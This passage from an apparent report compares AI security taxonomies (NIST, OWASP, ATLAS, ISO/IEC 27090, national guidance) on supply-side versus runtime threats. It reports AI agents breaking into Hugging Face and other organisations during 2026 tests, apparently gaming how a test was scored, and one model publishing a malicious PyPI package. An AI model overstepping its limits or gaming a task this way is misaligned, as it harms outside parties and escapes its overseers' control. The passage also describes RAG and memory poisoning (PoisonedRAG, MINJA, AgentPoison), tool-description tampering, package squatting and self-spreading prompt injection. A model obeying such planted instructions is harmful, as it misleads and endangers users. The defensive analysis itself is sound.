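In one such attack, PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes a document in two parts, according to Yang and colleagues. One part resembles the question the attacker expects people to ask, so the search software ranks the document highly. The other part leads the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Another attack, Phantom, needs only one poisoned document and can serve several goals.

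A poisoned document can belong in different cells of the table, depending on how it reached the system. If the retailer buys a product database containing the document before launch, the attack comes through a supplier before use. If the retailer's software automatically archives customer complaints and one of them contains the same text, the attack happens during use and involves no supplier. The model receives the same text either way, so investigators need a record of who added the document and when.

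An agent's long-term memory makes the boundary even less clear. Some agents save notes about past conversations and consult them in later ones. Yang and colleagues distinguish attacks that end with a session from those that persist across sessions. A hidden instruction in a review normally disappears from the model's input when the conversation ends, but if the agent saves the instruction as a note, it can return in a later conversation.

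In the MINJA attack, the attacker cannot edit the agent's memory and can only send messages. The attacker writes an ordinary question containing a chosen term and adds text that leads the agent to save a malicious record. When another user later mentions the term, the agent may retrieve that record. Yang and colleagues cite an average success rate of 76.8% from the original experiment. The attack reaches other users only if the agent uses one memory for everyone, so the retailer could contain it by giving each customer a separate memory.

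Once the agent saves the record, the attacker's message becomes part of the system. Restarting the agent or replacing the model won't remove it. Someone has to find and delete the record, which is much easier if the software logs which conversation produced each record.

An attacker can place a backdoor in an agent's memory instead of in the model. Yang and colleagues also describe AgentPoison, which plants records that stay dormant until a trigger in a later request causes the agent to retrieve them. They report success rates above 80% on several tasks. The attack requires no control over training data.

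Filters that look for unusual text will catch only some of this material. In databases that store links between facts, an attacker can change the links so that each retrieved passage looks normal but the passages together mislead the model.

### Tools and skills that agents fetch while running

Agents can find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They can also load "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for particular tasks. The GCSCC lists malware delivered through skills among the supply chain risks that have already emerged, and OWASP (2025) also treats components poisoned at runtime as a supply chain vulnerability.

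Yang and colleagues divide tool use into three steps: the agent chooses a tool, software loads the code, and the agent calls the tool.

An attacker can influence which tool an agent chooses by writing a description that matches common requests better than the legitimate tool's does. Attackers can also exploit models' tendency to invent plausible names for software packages. The same invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can predict them and register malicious packages under those names. An agent that tries to install one of the invented packages then gets the attacker's package.

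A tool that an agent loads may work normally until a trigger appears, or it may depend on a malicious package. Common package installers can run a package's code during installation, so the attack may succeed before the agent uses the tool.

An attacker can misuse even a genuine tool by changing the details of the agent's request to it. For example, a hidden instruction might lead the agent to call the retailer's own refund tool with the wrong account number. This is a runtime attack, and checking the tool's supplier would not prevent it.

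The supplier can also change a tool's description after the retailer has approved it. An agent reads the description to decide how to use the tool. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), a new description can change the agent's behaviour while the code and package version stay the same, and conventional supply chain tools do not check for this. For example, the supplier of a delivery tool might add a sentence telling agents to include the customer's phone number in every request. A hash of the code would still match, but the retailer could prevent this attack by including the description in the hash and requiring its own approval for every change.

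Logs may not reveal the problem either, because they would accurately show an approved tool receiving requests from an agent with valid permissions. Investigators would also need to know what the tool's description contained at the time.

### Systems that turn use into training

How an attack through a fine-tuning service is classified depends on whose system is under discussion. Suppose someone uploads poisoned examples to a developer's service and obtains an altered model. For the developer, this is a runtime attack, because a user has attacked a service that is already running. If the uploader is a contractor preparing a retailer's chatbot, then for the retailer it is a supply-side attack, because it comes through a supplier before the chatbot is in use. If the uploader is one of the retailer's own employees, it is an insider attack. An incident report therefore needs to specify whose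 system it describes as well as when the attack happened.

Systems that keep learning from their users create a similar problem. Microsoft's Tay was one example, and Vassilev and colleagues describe others. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that it would later let malicious messages through. In another case, attackers poisoned the VirusTotal malware-checking service by submitting slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the service then misclassified that family.

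Industrial systems can have the same weakness. Operators often retrain a plant's attack detector because the plant's normal signals change gradually. Researchers have shown that an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while the detector is collecting training data. The detector learns to accept those signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

In all these cases, the attacker acts while the current version is in use and before the next one is deployed. A delay between collecting data and retraining, which Tay lacked, gives the operator time to inspect the new data. Keeping the old version lets the operator undo the damage.

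### Stolen models

Theft can make runtime attacks more effective without altering any component. Suppose someone steals a copy of the model behind the retailer's chatbot. The provider still runs the original, so every signature and hash remains correct. But the thief can use the stolen parameters to calculate malicious inputs and test them privately, without rate limits or logging.

An attacker without the real model can prepare attacks on a substitute, but these do not always work on the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, success depends partly on the substitute's complexity and partly on how vulnerable the target is. If the attacker steals an exact copy of the model, differences between the substitute and the target are no longer a problem. The deployed system's filters and permissions may still stop the attack, because they are not part of the stolen model.

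The final attack looks like any other hostile prompt. If the retailer has a record of only that step, it might blame its own filter, when a breach at its provider made the attack possible. The retailer can restrict what its chatbot can do, but only the provider can replace the stolen model. The retailer therefore needs the provider to report thefts, even when the thief has changed nothing.

### One web page by three routes

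Suppose an attacker publishes a page about a kettle that the retailer sells. The page falsely lists the attacker's phone number as the one customers must call for a refund. It also contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to recommend that number. The page can reach the chatbot's model by three routes.

The model's developer might collect the page for pre-training. A single page among billions will almost certainly have no effect, and the attacks in earlier experiments needed at least a few hundred documents. The model doesn't follow the hidden instruction during pre-training, because it is only learning to predict the text. Judging by Hu and colleagues' results, the false statement about refunds is probably more dangerous than the instruction if the attacker can publish enough versions of it.

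The retailer's engineers might instead put the page in a fine-tuning set, where one page could have more influence, especially if they use software to turn it into question-and-answer examples. The software might produce 50 questions about refunds, all with the attacker's number as the answer. The conversion may remove the hidden instruction, but the wrong number will remain.

If the chatbot retrieves the page while answering a customer, one copy is enough and the attack can work immediately. The model might follow the hidden instruction or repeat the false statement as fact. A filter that removes instructions could stop the hidden instruction but not the false statement.

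| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Live retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model, though later training may weaken it | Until the retailer replaces its fine-tuned version | While the software can retrieve the page, or longer if the agent saves it to memory |
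| Who can detect it | Mainly the developer, before training | The retailer, by reviewing the examples | The retailer, from its retrieval logs |
| Remedy | Clean the data and retrain | Remove the examples and fine-tune the original model again | Block the page and delete stored copies |

The retailer can often work out which route the attack took. It can first ask the chatbot the same question with retrieval and memory switched off. If the wrong number disappears, the cause is probably a retrieved page or a saved note. If it remains, the engineers can ask the original model, from before they fine-tuned it. A wrong answer from that model suggests a problem with the developer's training, while a correct one suggests a problem with the retailer's fine-tuning examples. These tests are not conclusive, because models can answer the same question differently each time and a backdoor might not show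 up without its trigger.

Fixing one route does not fix the others. A model that has learned the number may still repeat it after the retailer blocks the page, and the chatbot may still retrieve the page after the developer retrains the model. The attacker can also edit the live page after an incident, so investigators need a hash or a saved copy to know what the chatbot retrieved.

### Whether the divide is still useful

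The best reason to keep the divide between supply and runtime is that it shows who can act and when. Chang, Saade and colleagues argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that a defence that works at one stage may be useless or insufficient at another. In the kettle case, the retailer's web team could block a retrieved page within minutes but could do nothing about the developer's training data.

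Chang and colleagues' framework shows the limits of a simple division between supply and runtime threats. It has separate taxonomies for MCP threats and supply chain threats, and its list of defences puts RAG databases under data security and agents' memory under agentic security, rather than under supply chain or runtime security. OWASP's list for agents, as shown in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, also separates memory poisoning from supply chain vulnerabilities. Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which has a commercial interest in AI security, and they rate their own framework as more complete than its rivals.

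The case against separating supply from runtime is strongest for agents, because they acquire components while running. Conventional software has a finite list of dependencies, which its developers can check before release. Yang and colleagues argue that no such list exists for an agent that chooses its own sources and tools. In their example, an agent booking a business trip to Berlin searches for hotels and finds a blog that promises a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs a software library that the blog recommends. Nobody knew at launch that the agent would use the blog or the library, so an AIBOM written then would include neither.

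*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* similarly argues that the software supervising an agent at runtime should check what the agent is made of and whether that has changed. The software it describes does not yet perform this check, so this part of the proposal is still untested in practice.

A single check before launch is therefore not enough, but timing still matters because each component can be checked before its first use. When the travel agent tries to install the library, software can pause the installation and compare the library with an approved list. The retailer can also forbid its agent from installing anything new. This would prevent some useful actions, but a customer-service chatbot probably doesn't need to install software to process a refund.

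Yang and colleagues recommend something similar, a registry that uses cryptography to confirm who provides each tool. They acknowledge that a manipulated agent can still misuse a genuine tool, so they also propose a second model to inspect each action before the agent takes it. But they criticise existing defences of this kind because the inspecting model reads the same malicious text and can be manipulated in the same way. Their own proposal has this weakness too, unless the second model never sees the untrusted text or ordinary software also limits the agent's actions.

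The divide is therefore still useful for assigning work, as long as organisations apply it to each component and keep its two questions separate. An incident record that gives the time of the attack, the route and the affected system can describe all the cases above, which the label "supply-side" or "runtime" alone cannot do.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI system that has been attacked can spread the attack to others. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that instructs a model in an email program to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contacts. If the recipients also use vulnerable assistants, the attack spreads like a worm. Yang and colleagues cite a demonstration called Morris II, in which an email agent leaked data and passed the malicious prompt to other agents.

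An infected agent might also write to a shared wiki or a software repository. Other organisations could then use that material to build their systems, so a runtime attack on one company would become a supply-side threat to others. In these examples, a human attacker still has to write the first malicious message.

In 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems without a human attacker directing them. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. One of those models published a malicious package on PyPI, and other people's systems ran it.

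Existing taxonomies cover these incidents better from the victim's side than from the developer's. Someone who installs the malicious package faces much the same threat whether a person or a model uploaded it. Approved lists and scanners work the same way in both cases and have the same weaknesses. If an agent altered a model on Hugging Face, a valid signature from the original publisher would still help customers detect the change. Hugging Face hosts models for many AI developers, so an attack on it could affect far more organisations than an attack on one developer.

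For the company running the agent, the incident is harder to classify. NIST's attack taxonomy describes what an adversary does to an AI system, but here the AI system did the harm and may have been working as its developer had trained it, with no need for anyone to poison its data or inject a prompt. The break-in at Hugging Face would also count as a conventional attack on computers, which the taxonomy excludes.

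NIST has recognised this gap in a request for public comments on agent security, published on 8 January (Federal Register, 2026). The request covers poisoned models and agents that read malicious data. It also covers "uncompromised models" that may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. One example is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal terms of its task in a way that its developer did not intend. If METR's account is right, the attack on Hugging Face may have been a case of specification gaming.

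Such incidents do not fit the two-by-two table when the affected system is the agent itself, because no attacker acted on it before or during use. Adding "AI" to a list of attackers would help potential victims, but the agent's developer would still need a separate category for harm the agent causes to others. That category belongs in a risk taxonomy because the developer has to manage the danger even without an adversary.

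## How other standards bodies divide the same threats

NIST classifies attacks mainly by when the attacker acts and what the attacker can change. OWASP also separates ordinary break-ins from attacks made through a model's input. MITRE groups attackers' methods by goal, and a group of national agencies led by Australia goes through the supply chain component by component. The scheme the retailer's security team uses affects which incidents the team records and what it calls them, but not which attacks the chatbot faces.

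### OWASP's three groups

OWASP's AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security with more than 300 pages. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it has over 170 authors, who revise it continuously. They divide threats into three groups:

- Development-time threats arise while people collect and prepare data and train or obtain the model. Data poisoning is an example.
- Input threats come from an attacker who uses the deployed model, giving it input and reading its output. They include evasion and prompt injection.
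- Runtime conventional security threats also affect the deployed system, but the attacker gets in some other way, for example by breaking into the server that stores the model.

The first group roughly matches NIST's training-time attacks, but NIST doesn't separate the second from the third. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* explains why the Exchange does. Attackers break into an AI system's database with the same methods they use on any other database, and existing guides cover those methods. Only the consequences are new, such as a change in the model's behaviour. An input attack needs no break-in, because the attacker sends messages through the same interface as every customer.

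The two groups also need different specialists. Security engineers already know how to protect a stored model with access control, encryption and checksums. Detecting suspicious inputs and outputs draws on statistics and linguistics. OWASP considers this typically a job for data scientists and model engineers.

A competitor could steal the retailer's fraud detector in three ways, and OWASP puts each in a different group. The competitor could query the detector thousands of times and train a copy on its answers (an input threat), break into the live server and copy the weights (a runtime conventional threat), or take the weights earlier from the machine used for training (a development-time threat). A limit on queries slows down only the first method. Encrypting the stored weights makes only the other two harder, because querying the detector doesn't require access to the file. NIST's taxonomy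 covers only the query method.

NIST and OWASP classify two other attacks differently. NIST puts measuring a device's electromagnetic emissions under model extraction, alongside querying, while OWASP groups it with break-ins to the live system. If an intruder alters the weights on a live server, OWASP classifies this as runtime model poisoning, but NIST counts model poisoning as a training-time attack. A search of both schemes for runtime threats will therefore find this attack only in OWASP's.

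The third group also includes leaks from the databases that RAG systems search. These databases often store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OWASP cites research that recovered 50% to 70% of the words from sentence embeddings, and other work that recovered up to 92% of short texts exactly. So if someone copies the retailer's embeddings, the retailer should assume the documents have leaked too, even if the originals are encrypted elsewhere.

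Another entry in this group, "agent escape", means that an agent acts outside its security boundary, for instance by using a tool without permission. OWASP distinguishes it from a jailbreak, which overrides the model's safety rules but can leave the agent inside its boundary. In OWASP's example, a user persuades a coding agent over eight messages to explore files it would have refused to look at if asked in the first message. The jailbreak works, but the agent doesn't escape because other software blocks access to those files. The definition of escape doesn't require an attacker, so it also fits the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems on their own, but it doesn't explain why an agent crosses the boundary.

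OWASP's threat groups overlap most in how they treat retrieved material. OWASP uses "augmentation data" to mean anything software adds to the user's input, such as retrieved documents, the system prompt or an agent's memory. It classes manipulation of this data as a runtime conventional threat, which by definition does not come through the model's input. In its own example, however, a stranger sends a support request containing an invented returns policy. An agent saves a summary to a shared database, and other agents then repeat the policy to customers. This example fits the definition of an input threat better, because nobody has broken into anything.

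OWASP's detailed pages are a safer guide than its summary matrix, which lists threats by the asset affected and the point of attack. The matrix's text version has no row for augmentation data manipulation, and it gives "runtime" as the point of attack for generic development and supply chain threats, which looks like a mistake.

### From the AI Exchange to ISO/IEC 27090

The ISO and IEC subcommittee on security, SC 27, began work on a standard for threats to AI systems in 2022. The standard appeared as ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). The entry lists the standard's scope as security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle, including the threats' consequences and how to detect and mitigate them. The standard applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and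 it offers information and guidance more than requirements that an auditor could check.

OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to this standard and 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard meant to support the EU AI Act. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, an email to OWASP's board, Rob van der Veer (2025) wrote that the project had contributed its framework to both. Van der Veer founded the AI Exchange and works on the ISO standard, so these claims come from people with an interest in the project's success.

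The page counts suggest that the ISO text isn't simply a copy of OWASP's. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), the German standards publisher's catalogue entry, lists the draft on sale in April 2025 at only 46 pages. Unless the page sizes were very different, the committee must have cut or condensed much of what it received.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on an independent website about ISO's security standards, outlines the published edition. It covers at least a dozen threats, including:

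- data and model poisoning
- evasion
- membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data by querying the model)
- model theft
- prompt injection
- output injection, in which a model's answer carries an attack on other software

Each threat gets about a page on how it works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets, much as OWASP's matrix does. Another covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, which resemble OWASP's third group. These similarities support OWASP's account, but they could instead have come from ISO/IEC 5338, an older standard on the AI life cycle that this one also draws on. Van der Veer was the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338.

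DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the June 2026 final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 at €233.60 and up. OWASP has waived its copyright in the Exchange, so anyone can reuse the text, including in a paid standard. The free descriptions of ISO/IEC 27090 list its main threats but omit the annex that maps them, so they don't show whether the standard treats a poisoned retrieval database as data poisoning, prompt injection or a break-in, or how much of OWASP's wording the standard keeps.

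*AI security standard 27090*, an ISO27001security blog post on the final draft, criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and paying too little attention to accidents, insider threats and harm to people outside the organisation. NIST's taxonomy also excludes accidents, so that choice isn't unusual. Neglecting insiders would be more serious, because a dishonest employee is a deliberate attacker and falls within the standard's stated scope. However, much of the usual advice on data poisoning applies whether the attacker is an employee or an outsider.

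### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains that both have two main levels, tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). These goals are mostly intermediate steps, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, while NIST's goals describe the final damage.

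ATLAS treats supply chain compromise as one technique for gaining access to a system. Suppose an attacker uploads a model file altered to contain malicious code. When the retailer's engineer loads the file, the code runs and sends customer records to the attacker's server. An analyst using ATLAS would record a supply chain compromise, then code execution, then data theft. The incident begins on the supply side and continues at runtime, and the analyst can record both parts without choosing between them. Recording the steps separately also helps investigators, because each step may leave different traces and each gave the retailer a chance to stop the attack.

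This makes ATLAS especially useful to people who study attackers' behaviour. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes it as a knowledge base for that work and contrasts it with general guidance from ENISA and Google, which does not directly provide data on attackers' methods.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that borrowing ATT&CK's tactics makes the two catalogues easier to compare, but that those tactics may describe advanced AI poorly. In August 2023, most techniques under the tactic "Impact" concerned damage to the AI system itself, and only one, "System Misuse for External Effect", covered using the system to harm others. MITRE may have added techniques since then, so the count is a weaker criticism today than the general point about borrowed categories.

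Chang and colleagues identified other gaps in December 2025, including attacks on systems that coordinate several agents. They attribute some of ATLAS's limits to its reliance on documented attacks. That reliance makes its entries more credible, because someone has used or demonstrated each method, but it also means ATLAS cannot list a new kind of attack until it has occurred. Chang and colleagues add that ATLAS does not prescribe controls, so a company needs another framework to decide what to do.

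*Securing AI Systems* also compares its list of attacks with the ATLAS and NIST catalogues. It finds no match in ATLAS for property inference or Rowhammer, although NIST covers both. It finds no match in either catalogue for "adversarial fine-tuning". This is probably the same gap as the missing identifier for fine-tuning circumvention in NIST's index.

### The Australian-led guidance

The Australian-led guidance on AI and machine learning supply chains, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For each, it lists risks, questions to ask and possible safeguards. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US co-signed it.

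This arrangement suits a buyer. The retailer could send questions about data to whoever supplied its training examples, and questions about models to the firm that hosts its chatbot, without first working out which stage of the life cycle each supplier belongs to.

The agencies also give NIST identifiers for most of the risks to data and models. They list five for data poisoning, including .013 for poisoning in general and .023 for backdoors. Low-quality or biased data has no identifier, because it isn't an attack. The guidance is therefore partly a risk taxonomy, even though the agencies map it to an attack taxonomy.

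Some of the links are misleading. The agencies map malicious code in a saved model file to part of .05, NIST's heading for supply chain attacks. NIST's current taxonomy no longer covers such files, so an engineer who follows the link will find the right heading but no explanation of the attack.

Under exposed training data, the agencies list .037, the identifier with two meanings. They evidently intend the privacy meaning given in NIST's index. They also list .031, which NIST uses for extracting the model itself. A company that counted incidents from these mappings could record a stolen model as exposed data.

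The guidance also covers runtime attacks. The agencies list evasion as a risk to models, since a developer can make a model more resistant before delivering it. They mention indirect prompt injection as one way an attacker can use poisoned data, but omit NIST's identifier for it, .015. Both choices make sense in advice about suppliers, but they mean that an attack the guidance covers may well happen after the supplier has finished its work.

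### ANSSI's attack scenarios

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a shorter analysis for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) groups AI-specific attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion. It then describes five scenarios that a company should consider:

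- An attacker compromises the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system.
- An attacker exploits a weakness at a supplier, such as the maker of a software library or a pre-trained model.
- An attack spreads through the connections between the AI system and other systems.
- People rely too heavily on the system, or use AI tools that the company has not approved.
- An attacker tampers with a training database, and the model later gives wrong answers.

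Indirect prompt injection comes under the third scenario. ANSSI emphasises the consequences of the attack, because a hijacked model connected to industrial equipment could cause physical harm. The retailer could apply the same reasoning to its refund tool, although NIST and OWASP would classify the attack the same way whether or not the chatbot can issue refunds.

The fourth scenario needs no attacker, so ANSSI also mixes failures with attacks. In the fifth, ANSSI says poisoning a training database takes significant effort, partly because developers' practices are making models more resistant. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues weaken that claim for gibberish backdoors, but it remains plausible for backdoors that make agents run commands.

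The Canadian, Singaporean, South Korean and British agencies signed both the French and the Australian-led documents, so they evidently didn't regard one way of dividing the risks as a replacement for the other. ANSSI's scenarios help managers decide whether and how to use an AI system, while the questions in the Australian-led document help staff who choose its components.

### Six attacks in four schemes

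The table shows where six attacks fall in four of these schemes. The ATLAS entries use MITRE's technique names from 2025. ISO/IEC 27090 has no column because the freely available descriptions of it don't include its detailed mapping.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP | ATLAS | Australian-led guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Data poisoning, at training time | Development-time: data poisoning | Poison Training Data, or AI Supply Chain Compromise if a supplier provided it | Data: data poisoning |
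| Poisoned model from a model hub | Model poisoning, also listed as a supply chain attack | Development-time: supply-chain model poisoning | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Models: model poisoning |
| Malicious package | Backdoor poisoning if it alters the training of a predictive model; otherwise mostly outside the taxonomy | Generic supply chain threat | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Software |
| Indirect prompt injection | Its own class, at inference time | Input threat | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect | Data: mentioned under data poisoning |
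| Theft of weights from a live server | Outside the taxonomy | Runtime conventional: direct runtime model leak | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | No separate risk; closest to infrastructure or third-party services |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Indirect prompt injection | Input threat or runtime conventional threat, depending on the method | RAG Poisoning | Data: probably data poisoning |

The schemes agree most on the first two attacks. NIST and OWASP place both before the system goes into use, and the Australian-led guidance assigns them to the data and the model, which a buyer can ask about before signing a contract. But this agreement is not strong independent evidence, because the guidance maps its risks to NIST's taxonomy and refers readers to ATLAS and OWASP.

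These sources agree less about malicious packages. ATLAS and the Australian-led guidance include them, since a software library is part of the supply chain whether or not it affects a model's learning. NIST includes them mainly when they change how a predictive model is trained. OWASP lists such threats but leaves the details to guides on ordinary software security.

Of these threats, the poisoned retrieval store changes category most often from one framework to another. NIST bases its classification on the model reading the poisoned document at runtime. The Australian-led guidance treats knowledge bases as data, whether or not a company trains on them. ATLAS has a separate technique for the attack. OWASP distinguishes planting a document from breaking into the database. It also describes false documents as "data poisoning of the retrieval corpus", although its matrix reserves data poisoning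 for training and fine-tuning data.

### The cost of using two schemes

Suppose the retailer has four incidents in a year. In the first two, strangers hide instructions in product reviews that the chatbot retrieves. In the third, an intruder breaks into the retrieval database and changes the returns policy. In the fourth, a thief copies the fraud detector's weights from a live server.

Under OWASP's groups, the retailer would record two input threats and two runtime conventional threats. Under NIST's taxonomy, it would record three indirect prompt injections and leave out the theft. Under the Australian-led guidance, it would probably record three cases of data poisoning and one infrastructure problem. Its count of data poisoning cases could therefore rise from zero to three if it switched from NIST's taxonomy to the Australian-led guidance, with no change in the actual danger.

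A label can also lead to the wrong safeguard. If the security team sees three attacks labeled as prompt injection, it may buy a filter that looks for hidden instructions, which would miss the altered returns policy. OWASP's scheme makes it easier to see that the team needs to restrict who can write to the database.

The two schemes' definitions also have to stay aligned. OWASP changes the AI Exchange continuously, while NIST has not updated its taxonomy since 2025. If the retailer builds a conversion table between them, someone has to recheck it whenever OWASP moves a threat. The Australian-led mapping to NIST's identifiers already has errors or ambiguities, even though security agencies from eight countries endorsed it.

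Even a perfect conversion table would not show the retailer's insurer how many improper refunds the company paid, because labels such as "indirect prompt injection" and "data poisoning" don't record losses. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), which proposes its own taxonomy, criticises existing catalogues for not linking threats to financial losses and for keeping application security and adversarial machine learning apart.

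OWASP, NIST, the SANS Institute (a cybersecurity training company) and four other groups formed MOSAIC in April 2026 to coordinate their guidance. They plan to agree on common definitions of safety, security and risk, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The AI Exchange has also released an early version of a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, a free service that links related terms and controls across standards.

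The SANS Institute says that conflicting guidance leads to incidents, but it gives no example in its announcement. It cites a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, which is a different problem. There is better evidence that comparing schemes creates extra work than that conflicting guidance causes breaches.

OpenCRE could make related passages easier to find, but publishers would also have to agree on what belongs in each class before two catalogues could be used to count the same incidents. MITRE, ISO and the agencies that led the Australian and French work are not among MOSAIC's seven named founders.

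## How risk taxonomies place the two kinds of threat

Suppose the retailer builds its chatbot on a model from a small company whose work nobody has checked. If someone planted a backdoor in the model, an attack taxonomy would classify the problem as model poisoning. But the retailer is at risk even if nobody attacks. The company might train the next version on badly cleaned data, or go bankrupt and leave the chatbot without a model. An attack taxonomy doesn't cover these events. A risk taxonomy can group them with the possible backdoor as dependence on an unvetted supplier.

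NIST's guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An attack taxonomy doesn't need to estimate either. For example, Vassilev and colleagues include white-box attacks, which require detailed knowledge of the model, although few real attackers have it. A company that lists its risks has to decide whether such an attack is worth worrying about.

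### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" sets policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies what could go wrong in a particular use, "measure" assesses it, and "manage" decides what to do about it and in what order. The framework treats security as one of seven qualities of a trustworthy system, alongside reliability, safety, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness, but it doesn't list attacks.

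A profile adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to a particular sector or technology, and AI 600-1 is the profile for generative AI. It lists 12 risks, including false answers, abusive images and environmental damage. NIST named some risks after their outcome and others after their source or what they affect, so one incident can fall under several. Two of the 12 are the most relevant to supply-side and runtime threats.

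NIST's "Value chain and component integration" risk covers third-party datasets, models and libraries that a company can't trace or hasn't properly vetted. NIST says generative AI makes this risk worse because datasets may be too large for people to check, foundation models are so hard to train that many companies reuse the same few, and developers may build the technology into many other products and services. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which component caused it. These problems can occur without an attacker. One of NIST's examples is a test dataset with wrong labels, which could lead a company to choose the wrong model.

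NIST's "Information security" category covers two risks. AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws in other systems, and AI systems are themselves open to new attacks. NIST's examples of the new attacks are direct and indirect prompt injection and data poisoning.

The two headings therefore don't separate supply-side from runtime threats. Data poisoning is a supply-side threat, but NIST describes it under information security, just after prompt injection. The headings come closer to separating attacks from poor control over suppliers. A footnote in the profile supports this reading, since it suggests classing value chain problems as malfunctions and information security as misuse by humans.

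NIST doesn't keep to this division in its suggested actions. myctrl.tools' *Manage 3*, a third-party copy of some of them, includes an action to test for value chain risks, with data poisoning and malware as examples. The profile tags each action with the risks it addresses:

- For the value chain, a company should list the outside parties that have access to its content and approve providers in advance. It should also record where it relies too heavily on third-party data and identify a fallback.
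- For information security, it should evaluate its safety measures before deployment and keep evaluating them afterwards.
- For both, it should assess suppliers according to what it uses them for, and monitor them for unauthorised changes.

Searching by tag can miss relevant actions. For example, NIST recommends contracts that specify a supplier's security requirements, but tags this action with information security rather than the value chain. The retailer's purchasing team would miss this recommendation if it searched only for value chain actions.

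The profile is also less complete than its 12 headings suggest. The actions it lists mainly address governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, because the working group that advised NIST concentrated on those subjects. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

### Revisions since 2024

NIST had not replaced its 2023 framework or 2024 profile by June 2026. Its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed both, with a note that NIST was revising the framework. NIST had also issued a concept note in April for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

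The White House asked for the revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to a compliance guide, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST later makes the same changes to the profile, they would mostly affect its entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The two headings on suppliers and security could stay as they are.

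A planned NIST profile may eventually provide a clearer division. *Cyber SI Profile* describes it as separating the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. AI 600-1 combines the first two under information security, although the retailer can do much more to secure its own chatbot than to stop criminals from using someone else's. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft profile.

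### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the Chinese standards committee, released version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It is guidance, not law, and sorts risks into three groups. Inherent technical risks come from the technology itself. They include model problems, such as biased or unexplainable results, and data problems, such as illegal collection and poisoning. Application risks come from the way people use AI, for instance to spread false content. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

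The first two groups match supply-side and runtime threats poorly, despite looking similar. The 2024 edition already classified inputs crafted to mislead a model as an inherent risk, although attackers send them to systems in use. "Application" refers to what people use AI for, not when an attack happens. The inherent group also combines attacks with ordinary defects, so a company that finds an inherent risk in its data still has to work out whether someone put it there on purpose.

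### The Coalition for Secure AI

Industry groups have produced schemes with more technical detail. Staff from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies led the work on *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, which is a project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS. The paper divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. It covers each of these first when a developer makes a model and then when another organisation integrates and uses it.

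The paper's tables list 36 threats, each with a description, a mitigation and an impact. Several can happen without an attacker. In "data drift", for example, the data a system receives gradually changes until the model performs badly. The retailer's fraud detector might start rejecting honest customers because shopping habits have changed since the developer trained it. Other entries cover mistakes in data cleaning, irrelevant fine-tuning data and software libraries that nobody maintains any more.

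The Coalition for Secure AI uses "supply chain" broadly enough to include runtime threats. It lists indirect prompt injection as a supply chain threat to applications because the hidden instructions arrive through outside data sources connected to the model. This resembles the "runtime supplier" of Yang and colleagues. The broad definition helps a buyer think about every source the chatbot reads, but a company that adopts it can't use "supply chain" to mean only problems it could have found before launch.

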